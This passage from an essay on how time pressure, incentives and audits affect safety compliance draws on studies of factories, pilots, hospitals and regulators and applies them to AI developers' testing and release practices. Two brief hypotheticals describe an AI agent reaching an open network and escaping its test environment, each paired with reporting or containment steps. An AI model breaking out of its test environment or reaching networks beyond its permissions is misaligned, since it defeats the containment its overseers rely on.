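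The same executive had earlier led a successful programme in the division's factories. Between 1988 and 1995 it cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one. Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference mainly to delay. Changes in a factory could show results within months, and the time they saved could be used for further improvement. A development project took more than three years, so engineers had to give up hours immediately for a benefit that nobody could yet demonstrate. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases, and the programmes differed in other ways, including how much new equipment people had to learn.

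Repenning and Sterman's model is a diagram of causes. They built it after both programmes had ended, using 64 interviews with 56 people, supplemented by company records, observation and earlier research. They did not estimate its parameters, so nobody can use it to calculate how much pressure will start the trap. They predict that the trap is most likely where improvements take long to pay off, where much else changes in the meantime, and where staff have little slack. Safety testing at an AI developer seems to fit all three conditions. A better test may pay off only by preventing an accident, and the company will have replaced the AI model long before anyone could count accidents.

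### A flow of small interruptions

Erosion of this kind takes weeks or years. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, modelled organisations that collapse within minutes. Their starting point was the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew of one aircraft faced a diversion, a limit on their working hours, a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages, none of them very unusual. As these problems accumulated, the crew noticed less and communicated less clearly, until the captain began his take-off without clearance.

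An interruption, in this model, is an unexpected event from outside that keeps people from finishing what they are doing. Rudolph and Repenning deliberately included only interruptions that people already know how to handle. Each one counts for as many units as it takes mental steps to resolve, so an aircraft with engine trouble counts for more than a routine arrival. Unresolved interruptions stay in a stock, *I*. Leaving out a short delay in how people perceive the backlog, the model comes down to one equation:

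change in *I* per minute = *A* − *N* × *f*(*S*), where *S* = *I* / (*T* × *N*).

Here *A* is the rate at which interruptions arrive, *N* is the normal rate of resolving them (10 a minute), and *T* is the time in which people want to clear the backlog (one minute). *S* is stress, the pace people need divided by their normal pace. The function *f* rises at first, because some pressure makes people work faster, then falls, because too much confuses them. Psychologists call this hump-shaped relationship the Yerkes-Dodson law.

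The backlog is steady when *A* = *N* × *f*(*S*), and a hump-shaped curve usually meets this condition at two levels of stress. At the lower level, a few extra interruptions make people speed up, and the backlog shrinks again. At the higher level, extra interruptions slow people down, so the backlog grows and slows them further. This higher level is the tipping point, above which the organisation collapses unless somebody intervenes, while at any lower stress it recovers by itself.

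Rudolph and Repenning first tested the model with a single burst of work. The simulated organisation recovered when the arrival rate doubled for one minute, but when the rate rose to 2.2 times normal for one minute, the backlog kept growing after arrivals returned to normal, until the organisation collapsed. They then let arrivals vary at random around an average of 10 a minute. The organisation coped with a standard deviation of 1, but with a standard deviation of 2 it held out for about an hour and then failed within a few minutes. A company that plans its staffing around average workload would see no difference between these two cases.

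To check that this result was not due to chance, they ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variability. Average survival time fell steeply as variability rose. At the lowest level, the shortest run ended after 78 minutes and the longest after 15,000, which is more than ten days. The staff, rules and average workload were the same in all of these runs, so the longest one lasted because interruptions happened to arrive in a more favourable order, not because the organisation was better.

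People inside the organisation get little warning. As stress rises towards the top of the curve, they resolve interruptions faster than ever, so they come to believe that a little more effort will always be enough. Rudolph and Repenning write that "until the tipping point is reached, things look fine". They suggest watching for a backlog that keeps growing while the rate of work first rises and then falls, but they say this pattern has yet to be tested.

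Their practical advice partly conflicts with the view that skilled workers should adapt rules as they go. When people are close to the tipping point, the time they spend rethinking can push them over it, so it is safer to follow a simple rule without question. Climbers on Everest often set a time at which everyone must turn back, wherever they are. They know they will think badly near the summit, so any debate about the time should happen at base camp. An AI developer could similarly agree, before launch week, that any unexplained result in certain tests postpones the release. Another option is to reduce the workload, for example by telling one of two teams to stop.

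The model has a weaker empirical basis than the one for the British bank. Rudolph and Repenning built it from published case studies and psychological theory, and chose its numbers for illustration. The Yerkes-Dodson curve comes from experiments on mice that received electric shocks in a maze, and some psychologists dispute how far it generalises. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for tasks that people must finish within minutes or a few hours, but acknowledge that studies of strain over weeks or months often fail to find the curve. The model also leaves out new kinds of problem, and AI developers face many of these.

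For these reasons, the model probably fits a team responding to a live security incident better than reviewers with a weekly queue. It also assumes that people must resolve every interruption correctly before it goes away. Unlike a pilot landing a plane, a reviewer can clear an item by approving it after a glance. An overloaded review team is therefore more likely to let its standard fall and keep the queue empty than to collapse in the way the model describes.

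### What 24 successes prove

The space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a crew before Challenger broke up on the 25th. An AI developer might similarly point to 24 releases without a serious accident. Some arithmetic shows how much evidence of safety such a record provides.

Suppose each release has the same probability *p* of failing, and no release affects another. The probability of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. If *p* were 5%, this would happen 29% of the time, so a clean record would be unremarkable. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

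(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 11.7%.

Twenty-four successes can't rule out, at this level of confidence, a failure rate of about one in nine. The 11.7% is only an upper bound, and a true rate of one in a million could have produced the same record. Dividing 3 by the number of successes approximates the bound, which gives 12.5% here. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 successes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. No developer will release that many frontier models, so if a company claims a failure rate that low, most of the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

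The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 24 releases came in eight groups of three, and the models in each group shared a base model and safeguards so completely that they would all fail or all succeed, the company would effectively have eight trials, and the bound would rise to 31%. A shared blind spot can be worse, because if no one had yet tried a certain kind of attack on any of the 24 models, the record would contain no information about how they would withstand it.

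It also assumes that the trials are identical. If the releases were independent but some were riskier than others, 11.7% would still be a valid bound on the average failure rate of those 24 releases, because for a given average, unequal risks make an unbroken run of successes less likely. But the company wants to know the risk of the next release, which could differ from that average. Challenger launched on a colder morning than any earlier shuttle, so the previous flights had not tested the shuttle in the cold that contributed to its loss.

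Drift makes the trials differ even when the product stays the same. In the hypothetical review team, the first items in the record had 8 hours of review and the later ones about 6. Adding them together gives a longer clean record, but part of it comes from a procedure the team no longer follows. The count also depends on what people record as a success, and experiments on near misses suggest that people are often too generous in deciding this.

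A good record is still some evidence. If someone began by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 24 successes they would put the chance that the next release fails at 1 in 26, or about 4%. That figure, too, applies only if the next release is like the others. But a developer usually releases a new frontier model largely because its abilities differ from those of earlier models. To rely on the old record, the company would have to argue, on grounds other than the record, that the new abilities don't create new ways to fail.

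## Experiments on time pressure, incentives and rule-following

Experimenters can test parts of these theories and models on people, on a small scale. For example, they tell some participants that they are late, don't tell the others, and record what each person does. If they assign participants at random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so a large difference in behavior probably comes from the message.

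### Late for an appointment

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes an experiment on time pressure with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student read a short text in one building and then walked to another to record a talk about it. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a man whom robbers have left half dead, and others read about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were already late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

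Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those who had to go straight over and 10% of those who were late. Students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than the others, and some of them stepped over the man. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would help.

These percentages come from only 40 students, and a mistake in the randomisation put too many of them in the middle group. The published averages imply groups of 8, 22 and 10, with 5, 10 and 1 helpers. One helper out of ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Hurry probably mattered, but the experiment is too small to measure how much. It is also only weak evidence that the parable made no difference, since 53% of the students who had read it helped, compared with 29% of the others.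 The experiment is therefore not a good reason for a company to skip reminding testers of the rules before a launch.

In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students recalled the man as possibly needing help, but some had not worked this out as they passed him. Others seemed anxious, and Darley and Batson thought they had been torn between the man and the experimenter who was waiting for them. Neither reaction looks much like weighing gains against penalties. The first resembles Cyert and March's sequential attention. A tester hurrying to finish before a launch might likewise see an odd result without recognising that it calls for a decision.

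The students had no written procedure to follow, though, and their hurry lasted a few minutes. The experiment concerns what individuals notice on a short walk, which is very different from how a company conducts a three-week evaluation.

### One word short of the target

Testers who run out of time also have to report what they did. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates a chance to misreport their work with, as far as they knew, no risk of being caught. In each of seven one-minute rounds, the students made as many words as they could from seven letters. One group had only to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, the 90th percentile in a pilot study. A third had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

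The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. Those who could earn money paid themselves from an envelope. Everyone put their workbook and answer sheet into separate sealed boxes, but the researchers could match the two because each student had a unique set of letters in the final round.

| Group | Students | Overstated at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words |
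|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 |
| Goal only | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 |
| Goal and $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 |

Careless counting would produce errors in both directions, but in the two groups with goals, overstatements were significantly more common than understatements, which suggests that many overstatements were deliberate. The evidence is stronger for the group with money than for the goal-only group. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A larger share of students overstated in the goal-only group than in the do-your-best group, but the difference just passed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.048) and would have missed it in a two-sided test.

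The experiment partly tests the theory that people break rules when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. With no apparent chance of detection, a purely calculating student would have claimed success in every round and kept all $14. About 70% of the students who could earn money never overstated their results, and only one took a dollar they had not claimed to have earned. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that small lies are easier to justify to oneself, and that people find it easier to take unearned money after falsely claiming to have earned it.

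If testers behave similarly, they may be most tempted to misreport when they have run 380 of 400 required prompts and must state on a form whether testing is "complete". They would probably answer more honestly if they had to enter the number of prompts they had run, because rounding up would require writing down a false number.

The students were anonymous, and Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that goals may not have this effect where other people can see the work. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it is weak evidence about habits that form over years. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* suggests that a series of high goals could strengthen the effect by wearing down people's self-control, which would matter for a company with one launch after another.

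The broader argument about goals is disputed. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued that managers set too many goals, with systematic side effects, but accepted that hundreds of studies show that specific, challenging goals improve performance. They continued the debate later that year in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*.

### Counting a lucky escape as a success

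An honest report can still mislead if people misjudge what happened. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) proposed that managers learn little from near misses because they count them as successes and then feel safer. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked people with and without space-programme experience to judge managers after a near miss. In another, they gave all participants the same information about possible failures, but gave one group an extra paragraph about past near misses. That group chose more risk.

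A few lucky escapes, like the shuttle's 24 successes, are weak evidence of safety. If engineers have established from hundreds of tests that a storm has a 10% chance of disabling a vehicle, three vehicles in a row will get through unharmed 73% of the time. A driver who feels safer after seeing this happen has learned little about how large the risk is.

The mistake is less clear when nobody knows the risk at the start, because each safe journey then gives some reason to lower the estimate. AI developers are usually in this position, so it is harder to show that a manager who relaxes after a near miss has made an error. Showing this would require finding out why nothing went wrong and whether the same thing would protect the company next time.

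The same team's follow-up, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), used decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. It found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but tended to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The wording of an incident report could therefore affect how cautious its readers are. For example, if an AI agent reaches an open network and happens to find nothing to attack, the report could record just "no harm", or it could add that harm was avoided only because the network was empty.

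Tinsley and colleagues count a good outcome as a near miss only if it depended on chance, and they exclude last-minute rescues. It is therefore unclear whether people also become complacent after a late safeguard works as intended, which might justify more confidence than luck does.

These experiments test whether a good outcome makes a warning seem less serious, which is one step in Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. They don't test how a committee turns that impression into a written approval, or whether the next committee relies on that approval. The participants' decisions were also hypothetical. Statistics on airline near misses are better evidence of whether whole organisations learn from such events.

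### Reading the steps in an emergency

People also miss steps they intend to carry out. A large hospital often has crises in its operating rooms, but any one clinician may rarely see a particular kind. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* notes that staff follow best practice unevenly during these crises and that their skills fade over time.

Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, tested a simple remedy with 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals. The teams dealt with 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Each team had written checklists for half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half. (These checklists are for emergencies, unlike the surgical safety checklist that teams use in routine operations.)

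The teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. After adjusting for factors such as hospital, type of crisis and fatigue, Arriaga and colleagues estimated that checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72% (95% confidence interval, 58% to 82%). Every team did better with the checklists. Each team worked both ways, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result.

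Every simulated crisis was urgent, so the trial tested a way to cope with pressure but did not measure the effect of pressure. Its results support Rudolph and Repenning's advice to follow a simple rule when there is no time to think, at least in emergencies that doctors already know how to treat.

*Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites similar results from other simulations. In a simulated intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key items teams performed from 7 to 9, and in a simulated surgical ward, a written aid reduced missed steps from 33% to 10%. But Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) reported the researchers' caution that the effect might not carry over to real operations.

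A randomised trial in primary care gives some reason for that caution. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports that checklists made no significant difference when staff handled simulated emergencies in their own workplaces. This does not prove that checklists have no effect, but the trial's other results suggest that they may have helped less because staff needed practical skills as well as reminders, and a checklist is a poor way to teach those skills. Staff used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of instances, and many teams struggled to ventilate a patient with a bag and mask.

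An AI developer could use a similar checklist when an agent escapes from its test environment, with steps such as cutting off network access, preserving the logs and calling a named person. Staff would need to practise those steps beforehand. A checklist would probably help less in a three-week evaluation, because people with plenty of time to read the procedure are unlikely to forget steps.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

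The strongest evidence about organisations comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. On paper, the system had many safeguards. Auditors needed suitable degrees and regular recertification, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

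The factories, the auditors and the regulator all considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a thorough one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors had probably skipped some of the required measurements. The regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically within about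 a week. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the trial investigators' own research centre, reports that 29% of audit reports under the old system falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particulates (smoke and dust), auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, but the true figure was 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of independent readings.

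The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately for the factories in the new one, where clients could no longer choose whom to hire. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people, and it supports the view that cheating is a response to incentives.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants.

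Duflo and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections in a larger group of factories. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and official citations more than doubled, but costly penalties such as closures did not rise significantly. In a preliminary analysis, pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the audit reform, but it fits the researchers' explanation that being caught matters less when several steps remain before punishment.

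The audit reform changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from this trial whether random assignment, central payment, higher fees, repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus had the largest effect. A blog post, *The plumbing of third party audits* (2017), argues that committed research staff made the repeat checks effective, that a weak public agency could not supervise such a system on a large scale, and that it would have been better to test a single, simpler audit. But Duflo and colleagues think the regulator could manage the reforms at little administrative cost. 3ie, which funded the trial, has reported that the regulator is changing its rules in response.

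The result may not fully apply to AI developers. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney within days, and it could repeat a test on exactly the same stored model even more easily. But both teams might fail to draw out a dangerous ability, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring. The Gujarat regulator also had penalties that factories feared, whereas enforcement of California's AI law has barely begun. Independent auditors might therefore make reports about AI models more truthful without making the companies much safer.

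### What randomisation adds

Random assignment lets researchers test whether strict auditors reduce pollution. If factories chose their own auditors, lower pollution at those with strict auditors could instead mean that clean factories prefer strict auditors. Random assignment also lets researchers test whether a checklist improves performance, because chance decides when a team has one.

Company culture is much harder to study by experiment. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to spend ten years either rewarding or punishing staff who delay a launch. Evidence on culture therefore comes from observing companies that differ in many other ways, and a company with an open culture may also have more money, better managers or less dangerous work.

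These experiments tested students, clinicians, factories and their auditors, among others, but none tested staff at an AI developer facing a real launch date. A developer could, for example, run its own trial by planting faults for its reviewers to find, as in the example of the invented review team, and giving a random half of the reviews a tight deadline. Major model evaluations are too rare for such a trial, but a team that does 50 reviews a week would have several hundred cases within two months.

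## Measured compliance in aviation, medicine and regulation

Airlines have a rule that works much like an AI developer's promise to pause. A landing aircraft must be stable by a set height, commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. A stable aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing and its checklists finished. A crew that can't meet these criteria, or stops meeting them lower down, must abandon the landing and climb away, usually to try again. This is called going around. Airlines set the criteria in advance, as AI developers do with capability thresholds, so that tired crews within sight of the runway don't have to judge what is safe enough.

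Most crews who are required to abandon an unstable approach land anyway. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, cites earlier studies in which 3.5 to 4% of approaches were unstable and crews continued 95 to 97% of those to a landing. In 10,000 approaches, crews should therefore go around 350 to 400 times, but they do so only about 10 to 20 times. A couple of airlines privately told the project team that their compliance was close to 100%, so the low rate isn't inevitable.

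The rate also depends on what counts as unstable. Most airline policies require a go-around if the aircraft exceeds any limit. Many airlines' monitoring programmes alert managers only when it exceeds more than one limit, and a US government data-sharing programme counts an approach as unstable only when it exceeds more than two. A crew that exceeds one limit and lands anyway can therefore break the written rule without appearing in the statistics.

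Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around (abandoning a landing to try again) could prevent 54% of all airline accidents, but this figure is uncertain. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share that a go-around would have prevented (83%). In one passage, the 83% refers only to runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and in another a similar figure covers all approach and landing accidents. Excursions make up about a third of accidents, so if the 83% applies only to them, going around could prevent about 27% of all accidents, which would still be a large benefit from one decision.

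### What pilots and managers said

The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots online for the project. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. Presage randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their last go-around or their last unstable landing.

| Average answer, or share of pilots | Go-around | Unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
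| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| We should not have made the decision we did (1 to 6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Commercial pressure, such as passenger connections, influenced it (1 to 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession influenced it (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| There was wind shear | 20% | 13% |
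| The runway was contaminated | 12% | 6% |

Few of these pilots said they landed because of company pressure. Most thought the approach was manageable, and 45% of those describing an unstable landing said their company reprimanded pilots for such landings. Blajev and Curtis call this normalisation of deviance, which fits the answers better than a calculation of gains and penalties. In the wider sample, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who described a landing.

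Some of the pilots may have judged well. Those who landed had better weather and better runways, and most described the landing as normal. But they tended to agree afterwards that they should have gone around, which experts would be unlikely to say if they were confident in how they had adapted a rule.

The comparison is weaker than the word "randomly" may suggest. The events had happened about three years earlier on average, so pilots may have reconstructed their reasons to fit the outcome. The groups were also very unequal, with the go-around group making up 16% of the whole sample and the landing group 36%. Either Presage deliberately asked more pilots about landings, or many of those it asked about go-arounds dropped out, in which case the groups may no longer be comparable.

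Presage had more difficulty surveying managers. Of the 880 people who visited the survey page, 164 finished, and the results cover 128 of them. Only 32% said they knew the industry's compliance rate, and those who gave a figure put it at 20% on average. Their average estimate for their own company was 34%, or 44% among those who quoted flight data.

Blajev and Curtis treat any company rate of 10% or more as probably wrong. But they had no access to the airlines' records, and airlines with unusually good compliance may have been more willing to answer. A safer conclusion is that many managers did not know their company's rate. Of the managers, 91% worked at companies that analysed flight data, but fewer than half of those reported a rate from it. The managers who saw the greatest risk were also more likely to say that they could only recommend changes, not make them.

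### Rewriting a rule that people ignore

Blajev and Curtis thought the rule itself needed revision. Pilots in the survey believed an aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet, but they could correct its speed or rate of descent down to about 500 feet. If a rule requires a go-around in many cases that pilots consider harmless, they stop taking it seriously in the dangerous ones. An unnecessary go-around also carries risks. About one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, and a long-haul pilot may fly a go-around only every two or three years.

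The proposed policy would remain mostly prescriptive but give pilots some discretion. Suppose an airline requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. For a long, dry runway with a headwind, the crew could agree before the descent to allow ten seconds, provided there was enough spare runway. For a short, contaminated runway, they would have to keep to seven. The pilots would use their judgement before they were under pressure, as climbers do when they set a turnaround time at base camp.

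Another proposal would require the pilot who is not responsible for the decision to state, at fixed heights on every approach, whether the aircraft is stable. After an "unstable" call at 500 feet, that pilot would repeat it every 100 feet until the problem was corrected or the call became "go around". If pilots have to speak only when they see a problem, silence may mean that all is well, that nobody noticed a problem or that the first officer is afraid of the captain. Because the new call would be compulsory, its absence would be a warning. An AI developer could similarly require testers to report, at fixed points in every evaluation, which planned tests are unfinished.

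Blajev and Curtis also recommended automatic alerts, compliance targets, and a follow-up without punishment after every unstable landing. The project's review committee wanted a trial in normal operations before the Foundation changed its guidance. NASA researchers worked on better criteria in *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*.

Five years later, IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' trade association, noted that procedures still varied and that there was no accepted definition of a high-risk unstable approach. It listed commercial pressure to keep to schedule among the causes. Approaches can also get worse when schedules are not busy. The rate of unstable approaches rose sharply in April 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, possibly because pilots were out of practice or because controllers offered them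 shorter routes in the light traffic.

Postponing a frontier model can cost far more than a go-around, which usually means some extra fuel and a short delay. If cost were all that mattered, AI developers would comply even less than pilots. But pilots decide within seconds, and those who land when the rule requires a go-around nearly always land safely, which repeatedly reassures them that the rule is too strict. A release decision takes days and involves many people, any of whom could object.

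### Over the course of a working day

Hospital staff must follow a simpler rule far more often, which is to clean their hands before and after contact with a patient. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) reports sensor data from 35 hospitals on whether 4,157 caregivers used a soap or gel dispenser when they entered and left patients' rooms, across 13.7 million opportunities to do so. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It fell faster when the work was intense, and it was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

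Fatigue is a plausible reason for the fall in measured compliance during a shift, but the work may also change. A nurse who looks in to say goodnight touches nobody, yet the sensor still counts a missed opportunity to clean her hands. If such visits are more common late in the day, measured compliance will fall even if she is just as careful with the patients she touches.

Compliance can also depend on who is working. In *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, compliance stayed at about 40% until there were 30 hand hygiene opportunities an hour, and then fell by about 1% for each additional one. Doctors and other staff did a larger share of the work at busy times, and they complied less than nurses at every level of workload, so part of the apparent effect of pressure may come from the mix of staff. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* (2026) reports a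 smaller effect, with compliance 1.3% lower for every 10% increase in bed occupancy, before adjustment for other factors. In *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, compliance was highest on the night shift, at 83% compared with 52% in the morning, but observers saw only 69 opportunities at night.

Overall compliance in these last two studies was 78% and 57%. The hospitals may really differ that much, but people also wash their hands more when someone is watching. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) recorded dispenser use electronically in a Canadian hospital and found that it was about three times as high within sight of a human auditor as elsewhere.

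Electronic monitoring avoids the need for a visible auditor, but it has faults too. *Internet of things in healthcare for patient safety* describes a hospital unit where recorded compliance rose until mid-2015 and then fell in 2016. The likely reasons included broken sensors and lower awareness among nurses, who had stopped getting daily feedback. A manager could not tell from the graph alone how much of the fall came from broken sensors. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) found that monitoring individuals raised compliance at first, but the gain faded. When hospitals stopped monitoring, compliance fell below its level before monitoring began.

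Fatigue also affects the people who check compliance. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, examined about 12,000 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors recorded about 4% fewer violations for each additional hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5% fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They also recorded more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance, perhaps because it made them look harder at the next one.

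Inspectors might visit cleaner restaurants later in the day, which would produce the same pattern. Ibanez and Toffel adjusted for lasting differences between establishments, which makes this less likely, but visiting times were not randomly assigned. A kitchen could also actually be cleaner at four o'clock than at noon. The effect of the previous visit is harder to explain in these ways, because poor hygiene at one restaurant does not cause poor hygiene at another.

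Much larger claims about public health rest on these modest percentages. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported that better schedules could spare Americans 19 million foodborne illnesses. If that is a yearly figure, it is about 40% of the 48 million cases that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates occur each year. Finding somewhat more violations would hardly prevent that many illnesses. The practical advice is still easy to follow. A company with several AI environments to review could start with the riskiest in the morning, or vary the order so that the same type of environment isn't always reviewed when the reviewer is tired.

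### Deadlines and earnings forecasts

Time pressure can also affect a single large decision made after months of work. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return must meet targets for how quickly it reviews their applications. The usual target was originally twelve months, or six for priority drugs. In principle, the agency never has to approve a drug to meet the target, because it can also refuse the drug or ask for more evidence.

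In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drug approvals bunched in the two months before the review deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal (95% confidence interval, 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of a new severe safety warning (1.2 to 20.5), compared with drugs approved at other times. The intervals are wide because regulators withdraw few drugs.

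Reviewers may take longest over drugs with ambiguous evidence, which could explain both the approvals just before the deadline and the later problems. If that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly, because their reviews took even longer. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

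FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal later in 2008, and Carpenter and his co-authors replied with a revised analysis. The original odds ratios are therefore best read as a rough indication. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before deadlines with more safety problems, and suggested that this happens because deadlines cut into deliberation at the end of a review.

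Even if the link is causal, the deadlines may still have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews under the law saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. An AI release can also help people who would otherwise wait for it. The lesson for a developer is that the last days before a fixed date are a bad time to resolve doubts, so it helps if missing the date is normal.

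Financial markets also put companies under deadline pressure. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, compared workplace injuries at American companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with those at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company that just meets its forecast has often had to make an extra effort, for example by cutting spending or increasing output at the end of the year. Injury and illness rates were roughly 5 to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts. These companies also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include maintenance and training.

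These data don't show whether managers knew they were trading safety for profit. Some companies may have come close to the forecast by chance, or may have had a surge of orders that increased both profits and accidents. Employers also keep the injury records. The true difference is larger than the measured one if managers under pressure to report profits also discourage workers from reporting injuries, but smaller or absent if the companies that just met their forecasts kept more careful records. The association was stronger where there were fewer unions and where insurance premiums responded less to injuries, which fits the idea that companies cut safety where cutting it costs them less.

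### A voluntary code without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the late 1980s, the industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to commit to the programme, much as companies promised at Seoul to write frontier safety frameworks. But in its first years, the programme required no outside certification and had no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

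King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked some 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government. They compared members' facilities with those of other chemical companies, adjusting for size and type of production, and found that members improved more slowly. They concluded that without sanctions, some companies had used the programme's good name without making the improvements it called for.

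Members and non-members differed from the start, and dirtier companies were more likely to join. A company that joins because of a pollution problem may improve slowly because the problem is hard to fix. Companies also estimate their own emissions, so members that began measuring more carefully could report higher emissions even as their actual emissions fell.

Two later studies addressed selection with statistical methods designed to find comparable plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. But in a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Both results may be right. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its workers, so managers have a reason to adopt good advice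 about preventing one, whereas the damage from routine emissions mostly falls on other people.

If the same reasoning applies to AI developers, voluntary commitments should work best against failures that would hurt the company first, such as theft of its model weights, and less well against risks that fall mainly on outsiders. The chemical association later made independent certification compulsory, and California's law gives AI frameworks a legal force that Responsible Care never had, so Responsible Care's early results apply only to purely voluntary promises.

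### The surgical checklist on paper and in the operating theatre

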